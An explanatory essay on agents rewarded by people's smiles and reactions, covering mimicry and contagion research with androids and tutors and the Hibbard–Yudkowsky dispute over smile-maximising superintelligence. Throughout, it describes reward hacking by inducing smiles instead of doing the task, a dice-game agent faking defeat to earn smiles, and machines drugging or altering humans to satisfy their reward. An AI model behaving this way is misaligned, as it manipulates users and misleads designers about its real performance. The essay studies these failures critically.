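# Agents that learn to elicit the smiles, laughter and approval they are rewarded for

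## Rewarding a machine with people's reactions

Some robots, chatbots and voice assistants learn from people's reactions to them. Their designers treat a smile, a laugh or a cheerful reply as a sign that the machine has done something right, and training makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reaction. But people smile for many reasons, often because somebody has just smiled at them.

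A robot that teaches a six-year-old to read could be rewarded for each of the child's smiles that software detects on camera. The robot can increase its reward by explaining the letters better, so that the child gets a word right and is pleased. It can also smile more, using the screen that serves as its face. If the child smiles back out of habit, the reward goes up just the same, but the child reads no better than before.

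### How the learning works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent (the robot, or the program that runs it) observes the situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. It does this whether or not the reward measures what the designer hoped it would.

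A designer can write down the reward for a board game in advance, such as a point for a win, but nobody has such a formula for good teaching or conversation. Instead, a person can watch the agent and supply the reward. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward function in this case as being in the person's mind. But people tire of giving feedback. Li and colleagues worked with TAMER, a method in which a trainer presses keys for good and bad behaviour, and they cite several earlier TAMER studies in which people gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little afterwards.

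People keep reacting with their faces and voices after they stop giving feedback by hand. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "implicit human feedback" for reactions that people do not intend as messages to the machine, such as a scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner. These reactions take no extra effort, since they happen whether or not anything is learning from them. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals, which a decoder turns into rewards for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to move objects around obstacles much better than with sparse rewards alone, and about as well as with a detailed hand-written reward.

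Using people's reactions as rewards saves designers effort, but the reactions are ambiguous. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. It may also come late, in anticipation, or because of something else in the room. In their experiment, seventeen people watched a cartoon bus drive around a grid, picking up passengers (worth 6 points) and hitting roadblocks (minus 1) or parked cars (minus 5). The viewers' pay depended on the bus's earnings. The six researchers then watched recordings of the viewers' faces, with the meaning of the events hidden, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where random guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best of them reached 0.57, the only result that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This suggests that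 faces carry some information about how well a task is going, but that even people who know what to look for read it poorly.

The bus had no face and could only drive, so the watchers could not have been returning its smile. If a robot has a face, people may smile just because it smiled at them. Cui and colleagues trained a network to estimate rewards from facial reactions, and they deliberately gave it no information about the agent's situation or actions so that it could be used for other tasks too. Such a network cannot discount a smile that came straight after the robot's own.

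An agent can treat a smile as evidence of what a person wants or as the goal itself. In Cui and colleagues' formal version of the problem, the person has a hidden reward function, their reactions are clues to it, and the agent should score well on that function. Simpler designs, such as the tutor robot above, reward the agent for the smile.

### Why one smile brings another

A display is the visible or audible sign of an emotion, and it may not match what the person feels. Psychologists have long regarded a smile that tightens the muscle around the eyes as genuine and a smile of the mouth alone as deliberate, though *Smile Mimicry and Emotional Contagion in Audio-Visual Computer-Mediated Communication* cites researchers who disagree.

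Mimicry is copying another person's expression without intending to. According to *An investigation of the modulatory effects of empathic and autistic traits*, facial mimicry typically begins within a second, and the psychologist Ulf Dimberg gave an early demonstration of it. Dimberg showed people photographs of happy and angry faces and recorded matching activity in the viewers' facial muscles. In *Unconscious facial reactions to emotional facial expressions* (2000), he, Thunberg and Elmehed later found the same pattern for faces that viewers had not consciously seen.

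In emotional contagion, a person comes to feel another's emotion as well as show it. The standard definition, given by Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson in 1994, is a tendency to automatically mimic and synchronise with another person "and, consequently, to converge emotionally". *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion* (Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014) breaks the process into stages: people copy an expression, the movement of their own muscles affects what they feel, and so they catch the emotion.

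The feedback step, in which people's own expressions affect their mood, is the doubtful one. According to *The association of negative mood with automatic and effortful facial expression mimicry*, the effect looks real but small after failed replications and a later large international study. *The shared neural substrates of emotional mimicry and emotional contagion* cites experiments in which the strength of people's mimicry was not significantly related to the feelings they reported. Another possible source of contagion is "social appraisal", which *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* discusses alongside mimicry. On this account, people treat an expression as information about the situation. For example, a child who sees the tutor smile may conclude that the lesson is going well. This would work as easily with words as with faces, so it could also apply to chatbots.

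Reciprocation, finally, is returning friendliness out of courtesy or social habit, whether or not one's feelings have changed. It is very common between people. In the conversations analysed in *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, participants returned about 72% of their partner's genuine smiles and 57% of the merely polite ones. But in *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour*, people who believed that their partner had rejected them returned fewer of the partner's polite smiles, though they returned genuine ones as before. Since the habit can depend on the relationship even between people, it may not extend to machines.

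The tutor robot's score is the same whether the child copied its smile by reflex, was cheered by it, or was being polite, because the camera registers only the child's expression. An agent could therefore increase its reward by smiling even if the theory of contagion were wrong.

### Two routes to the same reward

A simple equation holds the pieces together:

reaction = a × task quality + b × agent's expression + noise

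The reaction is whatever the sensor measures, such as how much the child smiles in a minute. Task quality is how well the agent does its job, and the agent's expression is how warm or cheerful it looks, sounds or reads. The noise is everything else that affects the reaction, such as a funny sound in the corridor, a bad night's sleep or a software error. The number *a* measures how strongly task quality affects the reaction, and the path through *a* is the task route. The number *b* measures how much the reaction changes when the agent's expression changes and task quality stays the same, and the path through *b* is the expression route.

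A tutor that smiles only after correct answers will see many smiling children, but most of them will be smiling at the correct answer rather than at the tutor's smile. Measuring *b* therefore requires varying the tutor's expression separately from its work. Warmth may also improve the work, if a friendly tutor holds a child's attention for longer and the child learns more. The equation counts that gain as task quality, and it is no cause for concern. The value of *b* can also be negative. A grin at the wrong moment can irritate or frighten people, which would give the agent reason to stop grinning.

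Even a small *b* can matter. Suppose quality and expression each run from 0 to 1, *a* is 20 and *b* is 5. Going from a blank face to a full smile adds 5 points. To gain the same 5 points by teaching, the robot must improve by a quarter of the scale. That is hard and may be beyond the robot's abilities, while smiling takes one command to the screen. Because the two terms are added, the best policy under this equation is to teach well and also smile, and the smile itself need not do harm. Problems arise when cheerfulness replaces something useful, such as telling a child that the answer was wrong, or when the designers mistake a rising score for better teaching.

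An agent's behavior can draw more feedback from people even as its performance suffers. In a study by Knox and colleagues, described by Li and colleagues, the experimenters deliberately made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback began to decline. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent ended up performing worse. The study does not show an agent learning to win approval, because the experimenters dictated the behavior and the feedback consisted of both positive and negative key presses.

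A machine learns to smile for its reward only if two conditions hold. First, *b* must be above zero for artificial agents, which depends on whether people respond to an artificial face, voice or turn of phrase as they do to a person's. Second, the machine must discover the effect, which requires a range of expressive actions to try and enough interactions to distinguish the effect from noise.

### The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

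The worry began with machines far more capable than a tutor robot. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), written for a column on computer visualisation, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how people could live safely with superhuman machines. He rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine would be good at exploiting the ambiguity. He proposed giving machines emotions instead, since emotions reinforce behaviour in animals. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.

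Hibbard foresaw some of the problems. He warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. He also thought it dangerous to design machines to seek human company, because people sometimes prefer to be alone, and suggested rewarding machines when people want to be with them. That would lead the machines to attract company without imposing it on anyone, but it would also directly reward them for being charming.

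Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought the plan would be fatal. In a May 2003 mailing-list exchange, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his answer, Yudkowsky said such a machine could satisfy its values by giving people a drug that makes them euphoric, or by making an enormous number of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He added that the design would seem to work as long as the machine lacked the power to do either. Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like this. He argued that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it never occurred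 to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example assumes what it should prove, because Hibbard cared about his wife, while the machine in his column gets its reinforcement from recognised expressions. A better model of the world would improve the machine's predictions about every way of producing those expressions, including the tape recorder.

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The draft quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces. In a message of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), published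 on his website, he argued that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a person.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that this judged a machine's stupidity by how far it strayed from what its programmers wanted. The machine is its code, not a separate reviewer that can reject the code for doing the wrong thing. While the machine is weak, it never encounters a galaxy of smiley-faces, so nobody corrects how it responds to one, and by the time it can make one, correction comes too late. In text that Hibbard (2006) quotes in a message of 15 June, Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart. But telling them apart requires only that they differ, while deciding which ones count as smiles requires knowing where people would draw the line, and the training examples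 are compatible with many lines.

Hibbard answered this objection too. He had already given up the hard-wired recogniser, as Hibbard (2006) confirmed on 7 June, and wanted one that would keep learning from people's agreement. People agree overwhelmingly that a smiley-face is not a human being, so Hibbard had a fair case about counterfeit smiles. A system that keeps checking its categories against what people say can correct mistakes from its first training set. Yudkowsky, however, thought a machine could manufacture people's agreement too.

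But accurate recognition of smiles does not answer the other half of Yudkowsky's argument. In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has succeeded, and that the machine's idea of a smile covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. Such a machine would behave well at first. Once it had the power, it would tear off a person's face, "wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". The recogniser would have made no error, because the smiles would still be on human faces.

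Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised a milder form of the objection on 7 June. Hibbard had asked his critics to assume a machine that reads emotions as accurately as any human. Powell replied that this machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that the reward should be "long-term life satisfaction", which nobody would attribute to a person in that state. Powell was unconvinced. He wrote that he would not do this to people because he cared what they said they wanted, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy.

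Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that a machine built on his plan would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still held that the smiley-face argument was wrong, but now called it moot. His admission also applies to a reward for long-term satisfaction, because a machine could increase that reward too by changing the people whose satisfaction is measured.

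### Counterfeit smiles and induced smiles

The dispute conflated two failures that need different remedies. One is a counterfeit, where the sensor registers a smile when nobody is smiling. The other is an induced smile, where the agent makes a real person smile by some means other than doing its job. The tutor robot could produce either, and the drug from the 2003 exchange is a further example.

| What happens | Is a person smiling? | Does the person feel better? | Does an accurate smile detector pay? |
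|---|---|---|---|
| The robot explains well and the child reads the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A picture of a smiling face fools the camera | No | No | No |
| The child returns the robot's smile out of courtesy | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The child catches the robot's good cheer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drug makes a person euphoric | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better recognition solves the problem of the picture. If engineers could reliably separate felt smiles from polite ones, it would also keep some of the polite smiles from being rewarded. But it can't distinguish a child who catches the robot's cheer from one who has just read a hard word, because both are smiling and in a better mood, and the face doesn't show why. In the equation, a more accurate detector reduces the noise but leaves *b* unchanged, which makes the expression route easier for a learner to find.

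Hibbard's long-term satisfaction would be a better reward here than detected smiles, because the ability to read lasts longer than a moment of cheer. But that reward arrives months or years after the lesson, and it is rare and hard to trace to any one action. Designers turned to smiles because they wanted quick, plentiful feedback.

Yudkowsky's story also assumes that the machine behaves well at first because it is "weak enough that it could only generate smiles by pleasing its programmers". This is plainly true of a machine whose only other options are to rewire faces or fill a galaxy, and the danger is then far off. But if *b* is above zero for artificial agents, the assumption fails much earlier, when far less is at stake. A robot with a screen for a face and a few hundred children to practise on would already have another way to generate smiles.

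## Whether people return the smile of an artificial face

People smile at robots. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), older adults talked with a robot and with a person they did not know. Software detected a happy expression at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with the robot and 22 with the person. But these counts don't measure *b*, because people smile at strangers and novelties whatever the other face is doing.

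### Eight minutes of small talk

In *Smile and the world will smile with you*, Krämer, Kopp and colleagues (2013) had 104 people make small talk for eight minutes with a virtual agent, an animated human-like character. The agent never smiled at some of them, smiled occasionally at others and smiled often at the rest. People smiled for longer when the agent smiled, but its smiling had no clear effect on how they rated it.

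So *b* was above zero for one measure of people's reactions and close to zero for another. Suppose a company trained two copies of this agent, rewarding one for the seconds its users spent smiling and the other for their ratings. Training would push the first copy to smile more but would have little or no such effect on the second. The first copy's reward would rise, although its users thought no better of it. With only about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on ratings. *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) reviews other experiments on smiling agents, some of which found that people judge a smiling agent more favourably, while others found no difference.

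*The Effects of a Pedagogical Agent's Smiling Expression on the Learner's Emotions* (Liew, Mat Zin and colleagues, 2016) reports that people smiled back at the agent even when they had not consciously noticed its expression. This suggests mimicry rather than reciprocation, since people are unlikely to return a smile out of politeness if they haven't noticed it. The experiment did not measure emotions, so it cannot show whether people also felt happier.

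### Copying an android

More detailed evidence of mimicry comes from Einstein, an android head and shoulders with skin-like material over 31 small motors. Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, recorded people's reactions to it by electromyography, which measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. They placed electrodes over the cheek muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth and the brow muscle that produces a frown.

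In the first experiment, students watched videos of the android and of a man making happy and angry faces. Nobody asked them to copy what they saw. The 29 students with usable recordings clearly mimicked the man, smiling when he looked happy and frowning when he looked angry. Only those who had rated the android as fairly humanlike smiled back at it, and more weakly than at the man.

Hofree and colleagues then put the android in the room with a new group and told them it was a robot. This time, 18 of the 19 students with usable data mimicked it, their cheek activity rising and falling with the motor that produced the android's smile. Their responses trailed the android's movements by a little over a second on average, which is similar to the delay between people in comparable experiments.

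They did this without liking the android or believing that it had a mind. A separate group who sat opposite it rated its capacity for mental states such as intentions and emotions at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its creepiness at 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 9. People have little reason to be courteous to a machine they find mindless and unpleasant, so reciprocation is an unlikely explanation. Contagion also fits poorly, because the students' cheek muscles responded to the android's angry face too, which included a grimace that stretched its cheeks. Someone who had caught the android's anger would be expected to frown, but not necessarily to copy the grimace. Hofree and colleagues therefore think the students were more likely imitating the movement, though they did not measure how the students felt.

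But electrodes can detect movements too faint to see. When Hofree and colleagues asked the students to copy the android deliberately, their muscle activity was roughly ten times as strong as when they responded spontaneously. A robot watching people through a camera might miss the spontaneous response.

A newer experiment suggests that a camera can detect people returning an android's smile. In *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues (2026) showed 26 adults in Japan the live expressions of Nikola, an android with a child's face. The participants saw Nikola on a screen with a camera hidden behind it, and software tracked the movements of both faces. The corners of participants' mouths followed Nikola's smile at delays starting at about 400 milliseconds. Parted lips and a dropped jaw followed sooner, at about 200 milliseconds.

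Hsu and colleagues also found that Nikola's movements helped to predict participants' later movements, even after their model accounted for what the participants' own faces were already doing. This was true of movements that didn't match as well as those that did. For instance, when Nikola's lips parted, the corners of participants' mouths tended to rise afterwards. They take this as a sign that people respond partly to the purpose of an expression, as well as copying its separate movements. Their analysis covers the timing of the response but not how people felt.

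These experiments are the most direct evidence for the expression route. An artificial smile can make people smile within about a second, even when they know that the face is a machine's. But the participants had little to do except look at the face, whereas people who use a tutor or an assistant are usually thinking about something else.

### When a frown earns the smile

Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018), in *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, used the same android in a dice game. Twenty-seven students each played 32 rounds with it. The student rolled first and saw the result, and then the android rolled without showing the student its numbers. The android was a teammate in some rounds, when its win counted as the student's win, and an opponent in the others, when its win was the student's loss.

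Half the time, students learned the result from a line of text. The other half, they learned it only from the android's face, which smiled if the android had won and frowned if it had lost. The researchers told students that these expressions were truthful. If people simply mimic what they see, they should return the android's smile in both roles.

Students smiled more when they won than when they lost, whether the face showed the result with a smile or a frown. They smiled about as much at an opponent's frown as at a teammate's smile, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two settings (p = 0.46). A sample of 27 is too small to prove that the reactions were equal. But if mimicry had been the main influence, students would have smiled more at a winning opponent than at a losing one, and they smiled less.

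In the competitive rounds, the students' expressions were the opposite of the android's, so mimicry, contagion and reciprocation don't explain them. The social appraisal account fits much better. On that account, the students treated the android's face as information about how they had done.

An agent in the android's place that was rewarded for the students' smiles would learn to smile when it was their teammate and frown when it was their opponent. A designer who tried to detect this by counting the robot's smiles could therefore miss it.

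The game would also reward dishonesty. The students never saw the android's dice, so an opponent that could choose its expression might look beaten after every round and get smiles until the students stopped believing it. The android in the experiment could not do this because the researchers had tied its expression to the result.

An agent also doesn't need a face to make people smile at good news. The students smiled about as much when text on the screen announced the result, and the android's face affected only their frowning. This matters for chatbots, which have only words. When the android delivered the news, Hofree and colleagues found more cheek activity overall in the competitive rounds than in the cooperative ones. A learner rewarded for smiles might therefore learn to choose the role of opponent if it could.

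### How the task and the body change mimicry

People's goals can affect mimicry even when nothing is at stake. Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Goal Matter?*, asked 45 people to name the emotions shown by four faces. One belonged to Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask from inside. The others were a virtual agent and videos of Furhat and of a man. Each face showed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, fear and disgust, and software checked whether the participants' faces made the matching movements.

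| Face | Expressions matched in the first second | Expressions matched in the next four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Man on video | 84% | 79% |
| Furhat on video | 66% | 73% |
| Virtual agent | 56% | 74% |
| Furhat in the room | 53% | 66% |

As in the android experiment, people mimicked the human more than the machines. But here people mimicked the robot in the room least, whereas they had mimicked Einstein more strongly when it was physically present. Participants liked the physical robot best of the three artificial faces. They tended to like an artificial agent less the more they mimicked it, although the relationship was weak.

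Perugia and colleagues suggest that the task explains this. People may copy an expression to help themselves identify it, and those who mimicked more in the first second were less confident of their answers. If that is right, people would mimic a face less when it is easy to read. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the pattern may have arisen by chance.

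The software also counted an expression as matched if the right muscles moved even slightly for a tenth of a second, so some matches may have been ordinary fidgeting. The percentages combine all six emotions, so they are a poor guide to how often people return a smile. Still, the experiment is a second reason, after the unchanged ratings in Krämer and colleagues' experiment, not to treat people's mimicry as a measure of approval.

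### Whether people feel happier

An agent that really cheers people up has at least given them something, even if its work is no better.

*A Study of Emotional Contagion with Virtual Characters* (Tsai, Bowring and colleagues, 2012) describes an online experiment in which 415 participants each saw a still picture of one of four characters, with either a happy or a neutral face, and then rated their own emotions. Those who saw a happy face reported more happiness. For a character called Utah, for example, average happiness on a scale from 0 to 8 was 5.60 among those who saw the happy face and 3.96 among those who saw the neutral one.

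In a second experiment, 572 people saw one of the characters as a co-worker in a story about decorating rooms at the office. They said how likely they were to help with the co-worker's rooms and do the whole job together, rather than work separately. The smile made much less difference than in the first experiment. Utah's smile raised average happiness by only 0.10, and the effect was statistically significant for just one character, Dia.

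Tsai and colleagues then told a third group the same story with the decision already made. For three of the four characters, the smile had a larger effect than it did when people had to decide, and the researchers concluded that having to make a decision dampens contagion. The evidence is uneven, since only one of the four effects was significant, this time for a character called Ellie, and Dia's became smaller when the decision was removed. For every character except Ellie, though, the smile had less effect in both versions of the story than it had on its own. Someone working through a problem with a tutor may likewise be less open to its cheerfulness than someone with nothing else to think about.

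These results fit contagion, because people reported a change in feeling. They also fit social appraisal, because people may take a co-worker's smile as a sign that the job will be pleasant. Tsai and colleagues did not record faces, so they could not tell whether people smiled back. People may also have given cheerful answers just because they had been looking at a cheerful picture.

### Smiles enhanced by software

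Oh and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk to each other through avatars, or animated figures. A camera tracked each speaker's face, and the avatar reproduced its movements on the partner's screen. For some pairs, software made every smile 1.5 times as strong. An earlier trial with smiles 1.2 times as strong had failed because people thought those smiles looked much like unaltered ones.

People whose partners had enhanced smiles reported more positive feelings after the conversation, averaging 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.57 for those who saw unaltered smiles. Their written descriptions of the experience also contained more positive words (4.3% against 3.0%). They also liked their partners slightly more, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Only four participants seemed to suspect that the smiles had been altered, and the researchers excluded them.

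This again looks like contagion, since people felt better without knowing why. It also shows that a stronger smile can affect what people write, which matters for systems that learn from the wording of users' messages.

But the participants knew they were talking to real people. The avatars smiled only when their owners did, so the smiles came at sensible moments, whereas a learning agent would have to learn when to smile. Oh and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that avatars influence people more than computer-controlled characters do. A machine's own smile may therefore have a smaller effect.

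### A tutor whose smile put students off

Smiling can also backfire. Liew and colleagues gave 107 university students a half-hour lesson in computer programming from an animated tutor called Michael. Michael smiled constantly for about half of them and had a neutral face for the others. His computer-generated voice was the same in both versions.

Students with the smiling tutor felt less self-assured and less curious about the subject than the other group, although the researchers had expected the smile to help. They also reported fewer positive feelings overall, but that difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups gave Michael similar ratings and had similar test scores.

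To find out why, the researchers showed the smiling tutor to another 56 students and asked what the smile meant. Nobody chose "happy". About 60% thought he was being polite, and the rest thought he was hiding his true feelings. Those who thought he was hiding something called the smile forced or creepy, and several complained that it did not match his flat voice. One wrote that it "feels like he is going to kill me". Those who thought he was polite were much kinder, and one wrote, "He made me smile and he looks like my dad".

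This result may not be reliable. The researchers made 13 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. They also taught the two groups in separate laboratories, and the rooms may have affected the students' mood. The students who judged the smile saw Michael on a screen four metres wide, which could make almost any face unsettling.

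Still, Michael's smile seems to have lowered students' mood in this lesson, the opposite of contagion, so a smile may not always lift people's mood. An agent rewarded for students' reported feelings would have had a reason to stop smiling. The researchers did not record the students' faces, so it is unclear what an agent rewarded for smiles caught on camera would have learned. People mimicked the Einstein android while finding it creepy, and some of Michael's students may have smiled back at him while feeling worse. If so, an agent rewarded for their smiles would have learned to keep smiling.

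### How large the effects are

The effect size *d* makes results measured on different scales comparable. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hofree and colleagues published the first value in the table, and the rest were calculated from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes in the other papers.

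| Experiment | What differed | Reaction | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofree and colleagues, android in the room | Start of the trial or peak response to the android's smile | Cheek muscle activity | 0.69 |
| Tsai and colleagues, picture alone | Neutral or happy picture | Reported happiness | 0.35 to 0.86 |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a decision to make | Neutral or happy picture | Reported happiness | 0.04 to 0.54 |
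| Tsai and colleagues, decision already made | Neutral or happy picture | Reported happiness | 0.19 to 0.57 |
| Oh and colleagues | Unaltered or enhanced smiles | Positive feelings | 0.52 |
| Oh and colleagues | Unaltered or enhanced smiles | Share of positive words | 0.58 |
| Liew and colleagues | Neutral or smiling tutor | Positive feelings | −0.35 |

The ranges for Tsai and colleagues cover the four characters, and Ellie has the lowest value for the picture alone. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for her result, but her averages imply about 0.07, so the evidence for her smile is weaker than the paper suggests.

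The android's value is not directly comparable with the others in the table. It compares the same people at two moments, one of which was chosen because the response peaked then, and this tends to make an effect look larger. It also measures what people's faces did, while the other values measure what people felt or wrote.

On this evidence, *b* is probably above zero for a smile-based reward when people are watching an artificial face or making small talk with one. In other settings, *b* depends on what the expression means to them, and a smile may not be the expression that increases the reward. None of these experiments isolates reciprocation, which would require varying how much courtesy people feel they owe the machine.

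### Conversations with a current android

Most of these experiments used a handful of expressions the researchers had chosen in advance. Newer robots can choose from far more. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026), the android Nikola held free conversations with 14 adults. A language model wrote Nikola's replies and picked the kind of expression to go with them, and the system then selected a face from a library of 676. After each conversation, which lasted about five minutes, the participants watched a recording and judged every expression Nikola had made.

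When an expression seemed strange for that point in the conversation, participants looked less at Nikola's mouth and moved their own mouths more in several ways. More facial movement was therefore not a sign of approval, and a reward based on a crude measure of facial expressiveness could favour the strange expressions. The study was small and exploratory, and it does not establish that the strangeness caused the reactions.

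Fujii and colleagues hope that robots will eventually adjust their expressions to the responses of the person in front of them. Nikola did not learn this way during the experiment. A robot that did could try hundreds of expressions, and what it learned would depend on which human responses its designers chose to reward.

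## A robot that timed its smiles like an infant

A robot that learned from people's reactions would have to learn when to smile as well as which smile to use. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) looked for the goal that best explained when young infants smile at their mothers. They then had a robot time its smiles as the infants did and measured how adults responded. *A Computational Approach to the Study of Social Interaction*, Ruvolo's 2012 doctoral dissertation, had already described the same work in more detail.

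### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The recordings came from 13 pairs of mothers and infants. Researchers saw each pair weekly while the infant was between 4 and 17 weeks old, and the mothers played with their infants as they would at home. The analysis used only the periods when the infant was looking at the mother.

Ruvolo and colleagues used a method called inverse optimal control. An engineer designing a thermostat starts with a goal, such as a room at 20 degrees, and works out when the heating should come on. The inverse problem starts with a record of when the heating came on and asks what temperature somebody had set. For the infants, the method has four steps:

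1. Model the partner. The researchers estimated how likely a mother was to start or stop smiling in the next 0.4 seconds, given who was smiling and how long it was since each of them had last started or stopped.
2. Suppose a goal for the infant, such as spending as much time as possible with both of them smiling.
3. Compute the best timing for that goal. For every situation, an algorithm works out whether smiling or not smiling leads to more of the desired state in the long run.
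4. Compare that timing with what the infant did, then repeat the process for other goals.

Reinforcement learning does the third step by trial and error, but here the computer could calculate the answer because it already had a model of the mother.

The dissertation compared 1,331 possible goals. Each one assigned a value to time spent in each of four states: both smiling, neither smiling, only the mother smiling and only the infant smiling. All the goals started out equally likely, and the recordings then changed their probabilities:

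probability of a goal ∝ P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and each action is a choice to smile or not during one 0.4-second step. In the model, infants choose better actions more often than worse ones and tend to continue what they are already doing. "Goal" here means only that the timing suits an outcome, and Ruvolo and colleagues do not claim that the infants were aware of having one.

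For 11 of the 13 infants, the most probable goal was for the mother to smile while the infant did not. For 10 of the 13 mothers, it was for both to smile. If the goals were random, each of the four states would be the goal for about three in 13. According to the UC San Diego press release *Babies time their smiles to make their moms smile in return* (2015), the result surprised the researchers, who had expected the infants either to have no goal or to want shared smiles.

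The evidence for the infants' goal is weaker than it looks from the figure of 11 out of 13. The researchers had too little data to model each mother separately, so they judged every infant against the same average mother. A goal that didn't involve the mother's smile also fitted nearly as well overall. The correlation between predicted and observed behaviour was 0.68 for that goal and 0.73 for mother-only smiling. These are close because both goals predict that infants are quicker to stop smiling than to start. For when infants began to smile, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.50. Ruvolo also repeated the analysis on randomly matched mothers and infants, to see how often they would favour a goal as strongly as the real pairs did. For the infants, this gave p = .02.

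In *Smiling in time*, Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026) later recorded 58 infants with their mothers, fathers and strangers at 4 and 8 months of age. When both partners were smiling, infants stopped at about eight times the adult rate, which left the adult smiling alone, as expected if infants had the inferred goal. But Salvadori and colleagues suggest that infants may stop because shared smiling is so exciting that they need a break from it. In that case, they would leave the adult smiling alone without aiming to.

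For a robot, the infants' reasons matter less than whether the timing works on adults.

### Why it pays to smile sometimes

If an infant's aim is for its mother to smile while it does not, it may still do better by smiling sometimes, because a mother left to smile alone soon stops. By joining in briefly, the infant gives up a moment of mother-only smiling but may keep her smiling for longer.

Suppose a mother smiles alone for five seconds and then stops, unless a one-second shared smile restarts the five seconds. An infant that never smiles gets five seconds of mother-only smiling and must then wait for her to smile again. An infant that smiles for one second after every four seconds of mother-only smiling gets four seconds of it out of every five, or 48 seconds a minute. The infant that never smiles would get as much only if the mother always started again within 1.25 seconds.

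Real mothers are less regular, but the infants' behaviour fits this trade-off. When infants ended a shared smile while the mother was still smiling, they were more likely than usual to smile again, most often after about one second. In Ruvolo's model, the waiting times that infants chose most often also produced the most mother-only smiling before the mother stopped.

The strategy depends on the mother becoming more likely to stop smiling the longer she smiles alone. If her chance of stopping were the same every second, a shared smile would not extend the time she spent smiling alone and would only take time from the game. A learner would also have to look a few seconds ahead, since an agent that cared only about the present moment would never give up mother-only smiling to join in.

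Salvadori and colleagues confirmed part of this pattern. Adults stopped smiling about twice as fast when the infant was not smiling, and with 4-month-olds they typically smiled alone for about five seconds. An infant's smile did not make adults start smiling significantly sooner. This suggests that the infants' smiles worked mainly by prolonging smiles adults had already begun. But nobody controlled when the infants smiled, so something else, such as the end of a game, may have made both partners stop.

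### Diego-San and the students

A robot's smiles can be controlled. Diego-San was a child-like robot with a realistic face, cameras in its eyes and software that detected smiles. Thirty-two undergraduates each sat with it for four sessions of three minutes, and a different program controlled its smiles in each session:

- The infant program used the timing found in the infants.
- The replay program repeated the smiles that the infant program had produced with the previous student, whatever the current student was doing.
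- The mirror program smiled when the student smiled and stopped when the student stopped.
- The infant plus program was like the infant program but more likely to match the student's expression.

The researchers supplied the timing of the robot's smiles, and the students' reactions did not change it, so the robot did not learn when to smile. This holds whether the infant program was the policy obtained from the inverse analysis, as the 2015 paper describes it, or followed the statistics of infants' smiles, as the dissertation says.

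Ruvolo and colleagues measured how long students smiled while the robot was not smiling. This time was longer with the infant program than with replay (t = 2.72, p = .011), mirror (t = 4.78, p < .001) or infant plus (t = 3.14, p = .004). The *t* value is the average difference between two programs divided by the uncertainty in that average.

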